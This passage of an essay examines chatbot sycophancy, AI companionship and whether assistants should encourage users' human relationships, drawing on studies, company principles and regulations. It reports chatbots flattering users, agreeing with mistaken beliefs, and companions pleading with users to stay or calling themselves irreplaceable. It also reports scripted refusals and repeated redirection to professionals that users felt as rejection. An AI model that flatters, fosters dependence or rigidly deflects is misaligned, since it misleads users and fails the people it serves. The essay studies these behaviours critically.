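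Other researchers are more willing to speak of addiction. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that might contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. It is a viewpoint article based on emerging clinical observations, so it offers a hypothesis to test. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research by Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, who found addictive patterns that affected some users' daily lives and partly blamed chatbot design.

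The confusion that Impram and Szabo complain about is easy to find. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, quotes one definition of generative AI addiction as an excessive attachment to AI systems that makes it hard to stop using them. A researcher who adopts this definition can't ask whether attachment leads to addiction, because it already defines addiction as a form of attachment.

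AI could change people's friendships without addicting them. Most people in a trial that took ChatGPT away for two weeks had used it mainly for productivity, and they still saw more of other people once it was gone. A woman might bring every small trouble to a chatbot, forget about it on holiday, and still ring her friend half as often as she used to. A developer who looked only for signs of addiction would conclude that she was fine.

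### Warmth changes the advice

A developer could stop using ratings and still end up with a more agreeable model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, with no raters choosing between answers.

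The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The difference was 11 points when a question included a user's mistaken belief, and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average.

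Training the models to be warm seems to have caused this, because three models given similar training on cold, direct replies did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as before on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer running only standard tests might not notice anything wrong.

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, making replies warmer without changing their content made no clear difference to people's willingness to make peace. But training a model to sound warmer can also change what it says, which could affect a quarrel. If the woman sounds sad about the cancelled dinners, a warm model may be more likely to agree with a mistaken belief that her friend is avoiding her.

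That last step goes beyond the main evidence, which comes from questions with right answers. Ibrahim and colleagues report early signs that warm models also affirm users too much when giving personal advice. But they used a simple training method on models from 2024, so companies with more elaborate methods may be able to avoid the trade-off.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why warm models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. People who want to seem kind often soften the truth, so models may learn from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. Raters may also reward warmth over correctness. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, an article on the limits of training from human feedback, similarly argues that assuming the user is right is an easy way to appear helpful. If the habit comes partly from human writing, changing the ratings will not remove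 it entirely. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists.

### Replacing the rater with written principles

Anthropic has tried to reduce sycophancy by changing who compares the replies. Using software, it found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. In typical cases, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

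Anthropic found that users challenged Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% elsewhere. Claude was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%). But the extra pushback explains very little of the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. If pushback has the same effect on every topic, six more challenges per hundred conversations would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point. Most of the difference must have another cause, and users' one-sided accounts are a good candidate.

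To train its next models, Anthropic wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways users had pushed back. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them by how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Ordinary preference training also compares replies, but it judges them by which one people like.

Anthropic then took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, gave the new models the first part and graded how they continued. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new scenarios caused the improvement, since much else had changed between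 the two models. A Claude model also did the grading, so it may share some blind spots with the models it graded.

Written principles can take account of the absent friend's side, but the grader that applies them reads only the conversation. It can check whether a reply mentions him, but not whether the woman rings him afterwards or sends an angry message.

### Later ratings and longer trials

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. It could do this by asking people a month later how they feel about a conversation. Delayed ratings would have reflected the declining appeal of relationship-seeking AI, whose lead on engagement shrank by 62% in the four-week trial, but they might not change a model very much. If the gap between the two replies about the friend shrank by the same proportion, from 0.405 to about 0.15, a model trained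 with β at 0.1 would still give the affirming reply 82% of the time.

By then, the woman may also have had a hundred conversations with the chatbot, and neither she nor the developer could say which reply had made the difference. Her later answer would still leave out how the friend was affected. If she has dropped him on the chatbot's advice and doesn't miss him, she may report being entirely satisfied.

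How a company defines long-term satisfaction also matters. It could measure how often people return, which is cheaper than asking them whether they are satisfied. But the participants who talked to relationship-seeking AI became more interested in future AI companionship even as its appeal faded, and a company tracking return visits would count that as success.

Asking raters how useful a response is might help more than delaying their ratings. Participants found relationship-seeking AI more engaging than the distant versions but no more helpful, either at the start or after a month. Similarly, people who chose the sycophantic AI were no more likely to rate its advice the most useful. Raters who have to judge usefulness may therefore be less easily swayed by warmth or flattery. This might not work for all flattery, since being told you are right can make the advice seem better.

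Longer trials can measure effects that user ratings leave out. A company could randomly assign users to different versions for six months and ask how often they took problems to friends, and how often friends came to them. It could easily recruit the thousands of people needed to detect a small effect, but frequent updates are a bigger obstacle. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, so a six-month trial of any one version would probably have ended after OpenAI had replaced it.

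Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a trait instead of a particular model version. Kirk and colleagues' steering method lets them vary how relationship-seeking or agreeable a model is while holding most other things steady, and what they learn could guide later models.

Trials and written principles are both needed. A principle such as "mention the other person's side" works like the penalty subtracted in the example, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give it. The chatbot gives the purely affirming reply 74% of the time with a penalty of 0.3, but only 28% of the time with a penalty of 0.5. Without evidence from trials about what happens to friendships, choosing between those penalties is a guess.

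The right weight also depends on the friendship. If the friend has belittled the woman for years, the purely affirming reply may be better, but the chatbot has only her account to judge by.

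## Whether assistants should encourage human ties

A company that decides how much its assistant should care about a user's friendships is taking a view on how that user ought to live. Suppose a woman whose friend has cancelled dinner twice asks an assistant to help her write a message ending the friendship. The assistant could simply help (neutrality), help while taking care not to turn her against him (restraint), or encourage her to talk to him first (encouragement).

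### Neutrality, restraint and encouragement

When a user asks for help writing a message that ends a friendship, a neutral assistant writes it well and doesn't comment on the friendship unless she asks. She has known the friend for years, while the assistant has only two sentences about him. Adults are also entitled to end friendships without explaining their reasons to an assistant. Because a popular assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people, even a mild preference for reconciliation would let one company's opinion influence many private decisions. If she asks whether she is being fair, the assistant can remain neutral without flattering her by saying that it has heard only one side.

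Restraint adds a duty not to weaken people's ties. The assistant still writes the message, but it doesn't call the friend selfish because of two cancelled dinners, hint that it understands the user better than the friend does, or make the user feel guilty for closing the app to see someone. Most people accept that they shouldn't damage other people's friendships, but few think an accountant, for example, should encourage clients to keep in touch with their families.

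An assistant that encourages human ties would ask a user whose friend has cancelled on her whether she knows why, and offer to help her find out. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that companions encourage time with friends and family and respond warmly when users mention other relationships. Even Eugenia Kuyda, chief executive of Replika, which sells AI companions, has said that its companions should help users connect with people they know and build new connections, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025). The main argument for encouragement is that an assistant is often the only one there when somebody decides whether to call a friend. If one sentence might save the friendship, the assistant needs a reason for staying silent as well as for speaking.

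*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, includes a requirement called "human-relationship encouragement". It applies only when a user shows signs of loneliness, dependence on the AI, conflict with friends or family, or withdrawal from people. The automated judge checks only for things an assistant should avoid, such as presenting itself as a replacement for people or consistently taking the user's side. An assistant could therefore pass without ever suggesting that the user call anyone.

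### Arguments for encouragement

One argument for encouraging human ties is that it corrects a bias that training introduced. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the raters' preference for the purely affirming reply, and a larger penalty would favour the reply that suggests asking the friend what is wrong. Correcting the bias justifies a penalty of only 0.405, so this argument supports restraint rather than active encouragement.

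Defenders of encouragement can answer that flattery isn't the only thing drawing people away from each other. Zhao and colleagues concluded that assistants may displace human contact even when people use them for practical tasks, and a more honest assistant would still be more convenient than a colleague. This is a fair answer, but the same reasoning would apply to cookbooks and search engines, which are also convenient and which nobody expects to encourage human ties.

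Another argument is that friends and family have interests of their own. When a user stops calling a friend, he loses her company without having had a say. But he has no right to her calls, and she is free to drop him for a bad reason or for none. He can fairly ask that the assistant not condemn him on her word alone, but a restrained assistant already avoids doing that.

The argument for encouraging human ties is stronger when the user owes something to the other person. A father who talks to a companion app every evening while his young son eats alone is neglecting a duty. The argument is also stronger when many small losses add up. If thousands of people in a town stop taking their small troubles to each other, some of their neighbours will be lonelier, though no single user has wronged them. An assistant shouldn't treat its users as a supply of company for other people, but it hardly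 does so by mentioning that a friend might like to hear from them.

Users might also approve of encouragement on reflection, even if it irritates them at the time. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used AI chatbots for their mental health. One, Sandro, wanted something more like a coach, who would suggest things to try and ask a week later how they had gone. A man who says on Sunday that he wants to see more of his brother may likewise be glad of a reminder on Wednesday, when chatting to the assistant is easier than arranging to meet.

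A company could ask users whether they want an assistant to encourage human ties, and make it a setting. It would still have to choose a default, because people who have drifted furthest from their friends may be the least likely to change a setting. It could find out whether users approve by asking them a month after they received such suggestions. Until somebody does, the claim that users would be grateful later is a guess that suits whoever is doing the encouraging.

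### Arguments against it

Some users already accuse AI companies of paternalism, meaning steering people's choices for their own good. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash against OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment or companionship, and one user compared the company to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), another study of the same backlash, has a category for objections to interventions such as "anti-attachment guardrails" and needless warnings.

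These users were mostly protesting about losing a product or having it changed, which is a much bigger imposition than a suggestion to call someone. A suggestion leaves the decision with the user, and friends make suggestions all the time. But a friend can see from the user's face that a suggestion was unwelcome and never make it again, whereas an assistant with no memory might repeat it every night.

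Concern for autonomy doesn't clearly favour staying silent about a user's human ties, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that supportive relationships can give people the confidence to act on their own wishes, and describes a concern that emotional dependence on AI companions may limit independent decisions. Someone who values autonomy should object to nagging and manipulation, but has little reason to object to a single question about those ties.

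Encouragement could also impose one ideal of social life on everyone. A nurse who has talked to patients all day may want a quiet weekend, and an assistant that treats her solitude as a problem is applying sociable people's preferences to her. Assistants can best avoid this by starting from what the user has said. If a man says he misses his brother, suggesting a call serves his own wish. *EUDAIMONIA* sets looser conditions for encouragement, which include conflict with relatives or withdrawal from them, though neither shows that the user wants more contact.

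Some people have good reason to withdraw. Siddals and colleagues interviewed Isabel, a 40-year-old woman who described a culture in which children owe their parents loyalty even if the parents are violent. ChatGPT advised her to contact her family only in very extreme situations. She said the advice had changed her life and that she no longer felt guilty or terrified. A judge following the *EUDAIMONIA* instructions might well mark it as a failure because it validated her withdrawal.

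A defender can reply that encouraging human ties doesn't mean encouraging every tie. Isabel had nobody to talk to about her family, so the assistant could have supported the break and helped her look for someone else to confide in. That reply works for Isabel but less well when a user's account is vague, because an assistant may be unable to tell a frightening husband from an irritating one. A needless suggestion to see friends wastes a moment, while urging someone to make peace with a violent partner could get her hurt. An assistant should therefore be much slower to recommend reconciling with a particular person than to recommend company in general.

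Being sent to other people can feel like rejection. Safety measures such as scripted warnings and referrals to professionals had disrupted chatbot conversations for most of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed. Li, who was 18, said this seemed like losing the last chance to talk to anyone. Anna told a chatbot that calling a crisis line hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional.

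Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this kind of damage "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argue that it may discourage people from seeking help again. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have a similar worry about laws that require chatbots to remind users they aren't talking to a human. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that such a reminder may leave an isolated person feeling more alone. It may also do little good, since people who grow attached to chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a human.

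Both papers offer arguments rather than measurements, and are mainly about scripts. Ni and Yang want chatbots to direct people to others, but more gradually, by asking what would make it easier to reach out or offering to draft a message to someone they trust. AirGee, a participant in the interview study, said the chatbot Pi encouraged her to talk to her therapist if things got too dark. She didn't take this as rejection, and called the experience with Pi life-changing.

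The objection that nobody knows whether encouragement works is harder to answer. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first, but the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending it ranged from 0.01 to 9.94.

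The chatbots that most persistently urged users to seek help didn't necessarily do it well. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was getting in the way. The most persistent chatbot, Gemini 3.7 Flash, rarely asked whether the user was safe once the subject had changed. The researchers couldn't say which approach was best, because the users were scripted and couldn't go and get help. They also point out that programmes to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes to it but not, on average, their behaviour. Similarly, a lonely user might agree that calling a friend is a good idea but not do it.

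This is a strong reason not to promise results but a weaker reason to say nothing, because ringing a friend is easier than ringing a crisis line, and people may respond quite differently to the two suggestions. The audit also casts doubt on whether an assistant becomes neutral when it stops suggesting that users turn to other people. The chatbots that stopped soonest tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80).

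### Hard cases

A housebound man with no close contacts gains little from being told to call a friend. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who has defended friction in friendship, makes an exception for people like him. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, Bloom (2025) argues that loneliness a person can't act on is just needless suffering. His example in Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) is an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits and who could talk for hours to a chatbot that would listen. Without the chatbot, such a person would have nobody to talk to, and Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, would judge the chatbot against that alternative.

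But a man with no close contacts may still have people he could get closer to. He might enjoy a weekly call from a volunteer, or a longer chat with his care worker. Axios reports that ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, reminds its users to connect with others. Another risk is that his relatives will visit less because he has a chatbot. An assistant can't solve that by encouraging him, because his relatives are the ones who need encouragement.

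An autistic woman who wants to practise conversation has already decided to talk to people, so asking whether she has considered talking to a friend would be redundant and faintly insulting. All three positions recommend much the same thing here: giving her good practice. In a Stanford study that Axios describes, autistic adults who practised with a chatbot called Noora developed empathy skills that carried over to real interactions. Good practice includes a partner who sometimes seems bored or disagrees, because the people she meets are unlikely to be endlessly patient. The assistant also shouldn't assume that she wants a busier social life, since she may just want to get through a job interview.

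Paternalism is a weaker objection with teenagers, since adults already make many decisions for them. AI Frontiers reports that Common Sense Media, which advises families about media, concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Bloom imagines a teenager who never learns to notice that he is boring people, because his companion treats every monologue as captivating. Encouraging human ties is easiest to defend at this age, but it matters which people the assistant recommends, because talking to parents is good advice for most teenagers and dangerous for a few. Oranoid, a 17-year-old in the study by Siddals and colleagues, left a group of mean friends at Pi's suggestion and felt freer and more confident.

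With a bereaved user, the difficulty is mostly timing. The person she would have called may be the one who died, and in the first week a suggestion to reach out to others can sound like a dismissal. She may need that suggestion more months later, when the visits have stopped. Bloom cites interviews with widows and widowers whose social circles slowly disappeared. Other people may also be grieving the same death. If the user's father has died, a call with her sister could comfort them both.

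Some users are content with an AI partner. Sara Megan Kay, who has a Replika husband called Jack, spent years failing to get what she needed from the people in her life, according to Axios. She says Jack is willing to disagree with her. If she knows Jack is an AI and hasn't asked for advice about her social life, urging her to meet people would be intrusive. The test in *EUDAIMONIA* makes an exception for users who have asked the AI to play a companion.

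Contentment is a good reason to leave a user alone, provided her AI companion didn't produce it by telling her that it was irreplaceable or that she should put it first. Chen and Hiniker suggest that getting used to a one-sided relationship can make the demands of reciprocal ones feel increasingly burdensome, so a user could sincerely prefer her AI because of a habit it gave her. But human partners also shape each other's tastes, and we don't usually distrust a wife's happiness because her husband contributed to it. We would distrust it if he had told her that no one else could ever replace him. Some companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* did roughly that, describing the relationship as irreplaceable and encouraging users to put it first.

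### Whether a machine can be a friend

If Jack is a real friend to Kay, she may be missing less than an outsider would think. Philosophers disagree about whether he could be. In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that it would be ridiculous to wish wine well, except by hoping it keeps so that one can drink it. Friends, he says, wish each other well for the other's sake, and each knows that the other does. By this standard, a user's fondness for a chatbot isn't friendship unless the chatbot also wishes the user well.

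The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that robots can plausibly meet even Aristotle's highest standard, virtue friendship. In a passage quoted in *Are friends electric?*, Danaher defines this as a relationship based on "mutual good will and well-wishing", admiration and shared values. Aristotle's lesser kinds of friendship are based on usefulness or pleasure.

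An earlier essay by Danaher, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, lists four conditions for the highest kind of friendship: friends share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals, and spend time together in varied circumstances. A robot with no inner life seems to fail at least the first two. Danaher replies that we can't see into our human friends' minds either and can judge them only by how they behave, so if a robot behaved as well as they do, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He accepted that the robots of the time didn't behave well enough.

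Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, objects that behaving like a friend is evidence of friendship rather than friendship itself. In her example, Ala treats Pia exactly as a friend would, but only because Pia's popularity helps his own, so he is still a poor friend. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, adds that we have more than behaviour to judge by. We don't believe that an actor on stage is really in love, however good the performance, because we know he is an actor, and we also know roughly how language models work.

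Klingsheim's distinction seems right, and it defeats the claim that friendly behaviour is enough. Prvulovich's point is less secure, because knowing how a model works would rule out feelings only if we also knew what feelings require.

*Friends are not "electric" (characters)* (Coggins, 2025) uses sociology to argue against Danaher's view. People who hide a stigmatised part of their lives, such as a gay man who lets colleagues assume he is straight, tend to reveal it to those they want as friends. Coggins concludes that friendship requires telling someone true things about one's life, and that a robot can't do this because it has experienced nothing. This would explain why the exchange seems unequal when a user describes a real childhood and a companion describes an invented one. But disclosure may not be essential to every friendship, since some people stay friends for decades while rarely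 discussing their own lives.

Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, defend such friendships by arguing that friendship needs only good intentions on both sides and mostly rewarding interactions. In their view, feelings are merely a sign of those intentions. A calm friend, for example, may want your success as much as an excitable one who feels more joy at it. But Prvulovich points out that a good nurse also has caring intentions and pleasant conversations with patients, without being their friend.

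Others take a middle position. In *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, Helen Ryland proposes that friendship comes in degrees and that people could already have some degree of it with robots. In a University of Leeds thesis, Hornsby argues that "quasi-friendships" with robots may be valuable to some people, though less so than human friendships.

An assistant can encourage human ties before anyone settles whether an AI can be a friend. On Aristotle's view, a person whose only companion is an AI has no friends, which is a serious lack. Danaher's view allows that the AI is her friend, but a friend who wishes her well would be glad for her to have others. Klingsheim notes that someone who tries to monopolise you is at best a bad friend, even if behaviour is all that counts in friendship. Danaher also expects robots to help human friendships. For example, a man who relies on a friend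 for his daily care might meet that friend on more equal terms once a robot does some of the work.

The friend the woman used to call has lost those calls, whoever is right. The dispute affects only how strong the case for encouragement is. If Jack already gives Kay most of what a friend would, there is less reason to urge her to meet people.

### Exploiting loneliness and failing to reduce it

A company's duty not to exploit loneliness is different from a duty to encourage human ties. It rules out making money by keeping people lonely or by playing on their fear of being alone. A company breaks this duty if its companion pleads with users to stay, or if the companion feigns friendship to draw out secrets for the company, a risk that Coggins raises. Companies will always be tempted to exploit loneliness, because they often earn more when people use their products more.

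This duty doesn't depend on knowing what makes friendships flourish, and it protects Kay as much as a teenager. Supporters of neutrality should accept it too, since no user asked for the pleading.

A duty to reduce loneliness is more demanding, because it could require a company to relieve loneliness it did not cause. We expect such help from people in particular roles, such as doctors, teachers and friends. A company that advertises a companion as a cure for loneliness has arguably taken on such a role. The maker of a general-purpose assistant has not done so, or has done so less clearly.

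But that company may still contribute to loneliness without exploiting anyone, by selling something so useful that people stop asking each other for help. If further trials confirm that this happens, the company will have more reason to address it. Even then, the duty to encourage human ties has exceptions, unlike the duty not to exploit loneliness. It gives way when the user declines, when the other person may be dangerous, or when suggesting human contact is likely to do more harm than good.

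Any assistant therefore owes its users at least restraint. It can also reasonably encourage human ties when someone is young or has said they want more company, as long as it stops if they decline. The case is less clear for the woman with the cancelled dinners, who has mentioned neither. The assistant could draft her message and ask once whether she knows why he cancelled. If she says she doesn't care, it should help her finish the message.

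## How an assistant can encourage human ties, and how to test it

Anthropic and OpenAI have published principles on how their assistants should treat users' relationships, and California and China have rules for AI companions. These texts differ in how much they require, but all leave most of the details to developers.

### What companies and governments already require

In *Claude’s Constitution*, the current version of which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith treat reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having "other beneficial sources of support". The constitution also calls fostering isolation corrosive and moralising disrespectful.

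Claude has to guess what a user would endorse on reflection. The constitution doesn't specify how often Claude should mention other people or what it should do if the user isn't interested. It distinguishes the people Claude acts for from others whose interests Claude should weigh, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give a friend's interest in hearing from the user.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a firmer rule (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant may not have any kind of relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. Neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch this rule off.

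The approved sample replies in the Model Spec encourage human contact only in some cases. When a user talks of giving up on friends who never understand, the reply suggests telling them so or talking to someone else the user trusts. When a user feels a little lonely tonight, the reply offers to chat and asks what would help, without mentioning other people. OpenAI requires restraint in every case but gives no general rule for when the assistant should also encourage human contact. The Model Spec also forbids steering users in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda, which a critic could cite against any unrequested suggestion to call someone.

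OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but someone still has to decide which time is beneficial.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training models to encourage human contact when a user seems attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, or about a million people if ChatGPT had 700 million users. The updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, according to automated graders, up from 50% for the previous version. Expert clinicians also preferred the new model to GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the replies. These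 tests did not measure what users did after reading ChatGPT's replies.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law, as signed in October 2025, doesn't address users' relationships with other people, so a chatbot wouldn't violate it by telling an adult that his friends don't deserve him. The state Senate has since passed SB 300, which would amend the section that contains most of these duties (California Legislature,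 *Companion chatbots*, SB 300 record).

China's rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, address human relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says providers may not cater to users so excessively that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not design a service to replace social interaction, offer minors a virtual partner or relative, or obstruct anyone who wants to leave a conversation. A Japanese translation of the full text, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that after every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind all users, not just those who seem dependent, to watch their time. The rules also encourage companionship services for older people.

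The Chinese rules don't explain how to establish that a chatbot has damaged a friendship. Providers must submit safety assessments that cover users' ages and how long they use the service, but the assessments don't have to cover users' relationships. The fines are small, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The rules exclude work assistants and other services without ongoing emotional interaction, although the trial that took ChatGPT away for two weeks suggests that practical use can displace human contact too.

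*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison based on the Chinese draft, attributes the difference to how each country views the user. American laws let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and counts harm to their social relationships among the risks.

### Six methods, from least to most intrusive

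At a minimum, an assistant should avoid disparaging people who aren't in the conversation, which it can do without knowing anything about them. But an assistant that is too restrained can become evasive. If a woman writes that her husband hit her, the assistant should call that violence. It should say plainly what a person did, but avoid judging their character on little evidence. Developers who only count the model's harsh words will miss much of the problem, because a model can agree with every insult the user offers without adding any.

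The assistant can also bring up how the other person might see things, which sycophantic replies tend to leave out. But it has heard only one side of the story, so it is guessing. If it tells the woman that her friend is probably overwhelmed at work, it may be inventing an excuse for someone who has lost interest in her. A question such as "Has he gone quiet before?" is safer, because she has known him for years.

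An assistant can go further by helping the user prepare for a conversation. Exchange theory predicts that people will call more often when calling takes less effort. But the preparation can also replace the conversation. After an hour of drafting, the woman may feel so much better that she never sends anything. Or she may send a polished message that doesn't sound like her. An assistant can reduce both risks by offering a rough first line and leaving the rest to her.

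Asking whether anyone else knows about a problem is more personal, but the answer is useful because someone who has already told her sister needs different help from someone who has nobody to tell. If the assistant asks abruptly, the question can sound like an item on a form, and it may hurt a person with no one to name. Some people also have good reasons for keeping quiet, such as a teenager who hasn't told his parents he is gay. OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers AI to people ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. The user might mention shame, distance or a friend who never listens, and the assistant could help with each in a different way.

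Suggesting contact is most likely to help when the user has already named someone, because a vague suggestion to reach out to loved ones is easy to ignore. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help might come to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. Training a model to mention friends in every emotional conversation could have the same effect. It would be better for the assistant to suggest one person and one small step, then drop the subject if the user declines.

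Reminders and time limits are the most intrusive measures, because they interrupt people whatever they are talking about. They are also the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can check them without reading conversations. But a woman who asks an AI twenty quick questions a day that she used to ask colleagues will never see a two-hour reminder, while a housebound man may see one every evening. Strict limits may also send people to another product, as happened when the companion app Soulmate closed.

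Developers can look for different signs that each method is failing:

| Method | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Not disparaging absent people | Domestic violence advisers find the replies to accounts of abuse too mild |
| Raising the other person's view | The assistant's guesses don't match what friends say when researchers ask them |
| Preparing a conversation | A week later, users haven't had the conversation |
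| Asking who else knows | Users change the subject or leave straight after the question |
| Suggesting contact | Users agree but contact nobody, or stop mentioning that they are lonely |
| Reminding or limiting | People use this product less but use AI just as much overall |

### A chatbot that guides two people

An assistant can also take part in a conversation between people. In *REMINI*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that guides couples, friends or relatives in sharing good memories. It builds rapport, asks the two people to tell a memory, add detail and reflect on it, and then sums up what they have shared. It writes its next message when one of them presses a button, so they can talk to each other in between.

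The experiment, with 24 pairs of people, compared Remini with a simpler chatbot that gave only brief prompts to recall a memory. People's mood and sense of connection improved with both chatbots, but more with Remini. Remini's users also found their partners more responsive, told more detailed stories and disclosed more to each other.

Both people shared things about themselves because both had a past to talk about. The guidance may also have helped, since giving people something to talk about doesn't ensure that they take turns. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier storytelling tool, based on family photos, that grandparents and grandchildren used together, with the grandparents doing most of the talking.

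With so few pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. It also lacked a group that talked without a chatbot, and those people might have done just as well. More importantly, the participants had already agreed to spend time sharing happy memories with someone close to them. A woman whose friend has stopped replying has to get him to answer first, and she wants to discuss something unpleasant. Remini is therefore promising evidence that AI can improve a conversation between two willing people, but it doesn't show that an assistant can get one started.

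### Three replies to a friend's silence

Suppose the woman told her friend that she had lost her job, and ten days later he still hasn't answered. She tells an assistant about it and adds, "I guess I know where I stand." Here are three replies it could give, each divided into four lines:

| Line | Purely validating | Sends her away | Helps and leaves room for the friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "That's so hurtful. You deserve better." | "I'm sorry you're feeling this way." | "Ten days is a long time to wait after telling him that. I'm sorry about the job, too." |
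| 2 | "Someone who cared would have answered." | "As an AI, I can't replace human connection." | "I can't tell why he's gone quiet. Is that like him?" |
| 3 | "You've obviously put more into this friendship than he has." | "Please consider talking to a friend or a therapist." | "If you want to find out, you could write, 'I was hoping to hear from you after I told you about the job. Are you all right?'" |
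| 4 | "I'm always here for you." | "Take care." | "Or we could talk about the job first. Which would help more?" |

All three replies open with sympathy, but "You deserve better" blames the friend. "I'm sorry you're feeling this way" would fit almost any sad message. The reply that mentions the ten days and the job responds to what she wrote without deciding whether he has done anything wrong.

The second line of the validating reply treats silence as proof that he doesn't care. The reply that sends her away brings up the limits of AI, which she hadn't asked about. In the helpful reply, the assistant admits what it can't know and asks her about something she can judge. If she answers that he disappears whenever she has bad news, that would support her view of him, and the assistant should take it seriously.

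In the third line, the validating reply encourages her to keep score, though the assistant doesn't know how much either of them has put into the friendship. The reply that sends her away recommends talking to a friend when a friend's silence is the problem. In the suggested message, she tells him what she had hoped for without accusing him of anything, and asks how he is. Unlike the other two replies, this gives her a chance to support him if he has been ill or has troubles of his own.

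By the fourth line, "I'm always here for you" invites her to compare the assistant with a friend who isn't, and "Take care" ends the conversation. Offering to talk about the job lets her get help whether or not she writes to him.

The helpful reply has weaknesses too. It is longer than the others, and someone who is upset may not want to answer two questions. If the friend tends to punish her for complaining, the message could make things worse. If she says she is finished with him, the assistant should talk about the job and not bring him up.

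### A six-month trial

None of the trials described so far tested whether replies like this bring people closer to their friends. A company could test it by recruiting adults who have recently discussed a relationship with its assistant, and randomly assigning each of them to one of three versions for six months:

- The standard version is the one the company already offers.
- The even-handed version avoids disparaging absent people, raises their possible point of view and offers help with preparing a conversation.
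- The encouraging version does the same, but also asks who else knows and suggests contacting someone. It makes one suggestion per problem and stops if the user declines.

Reminders would need a separate trial on companion apps, since people probably spend two hours at a stretch with a general-purpose assistant less often.

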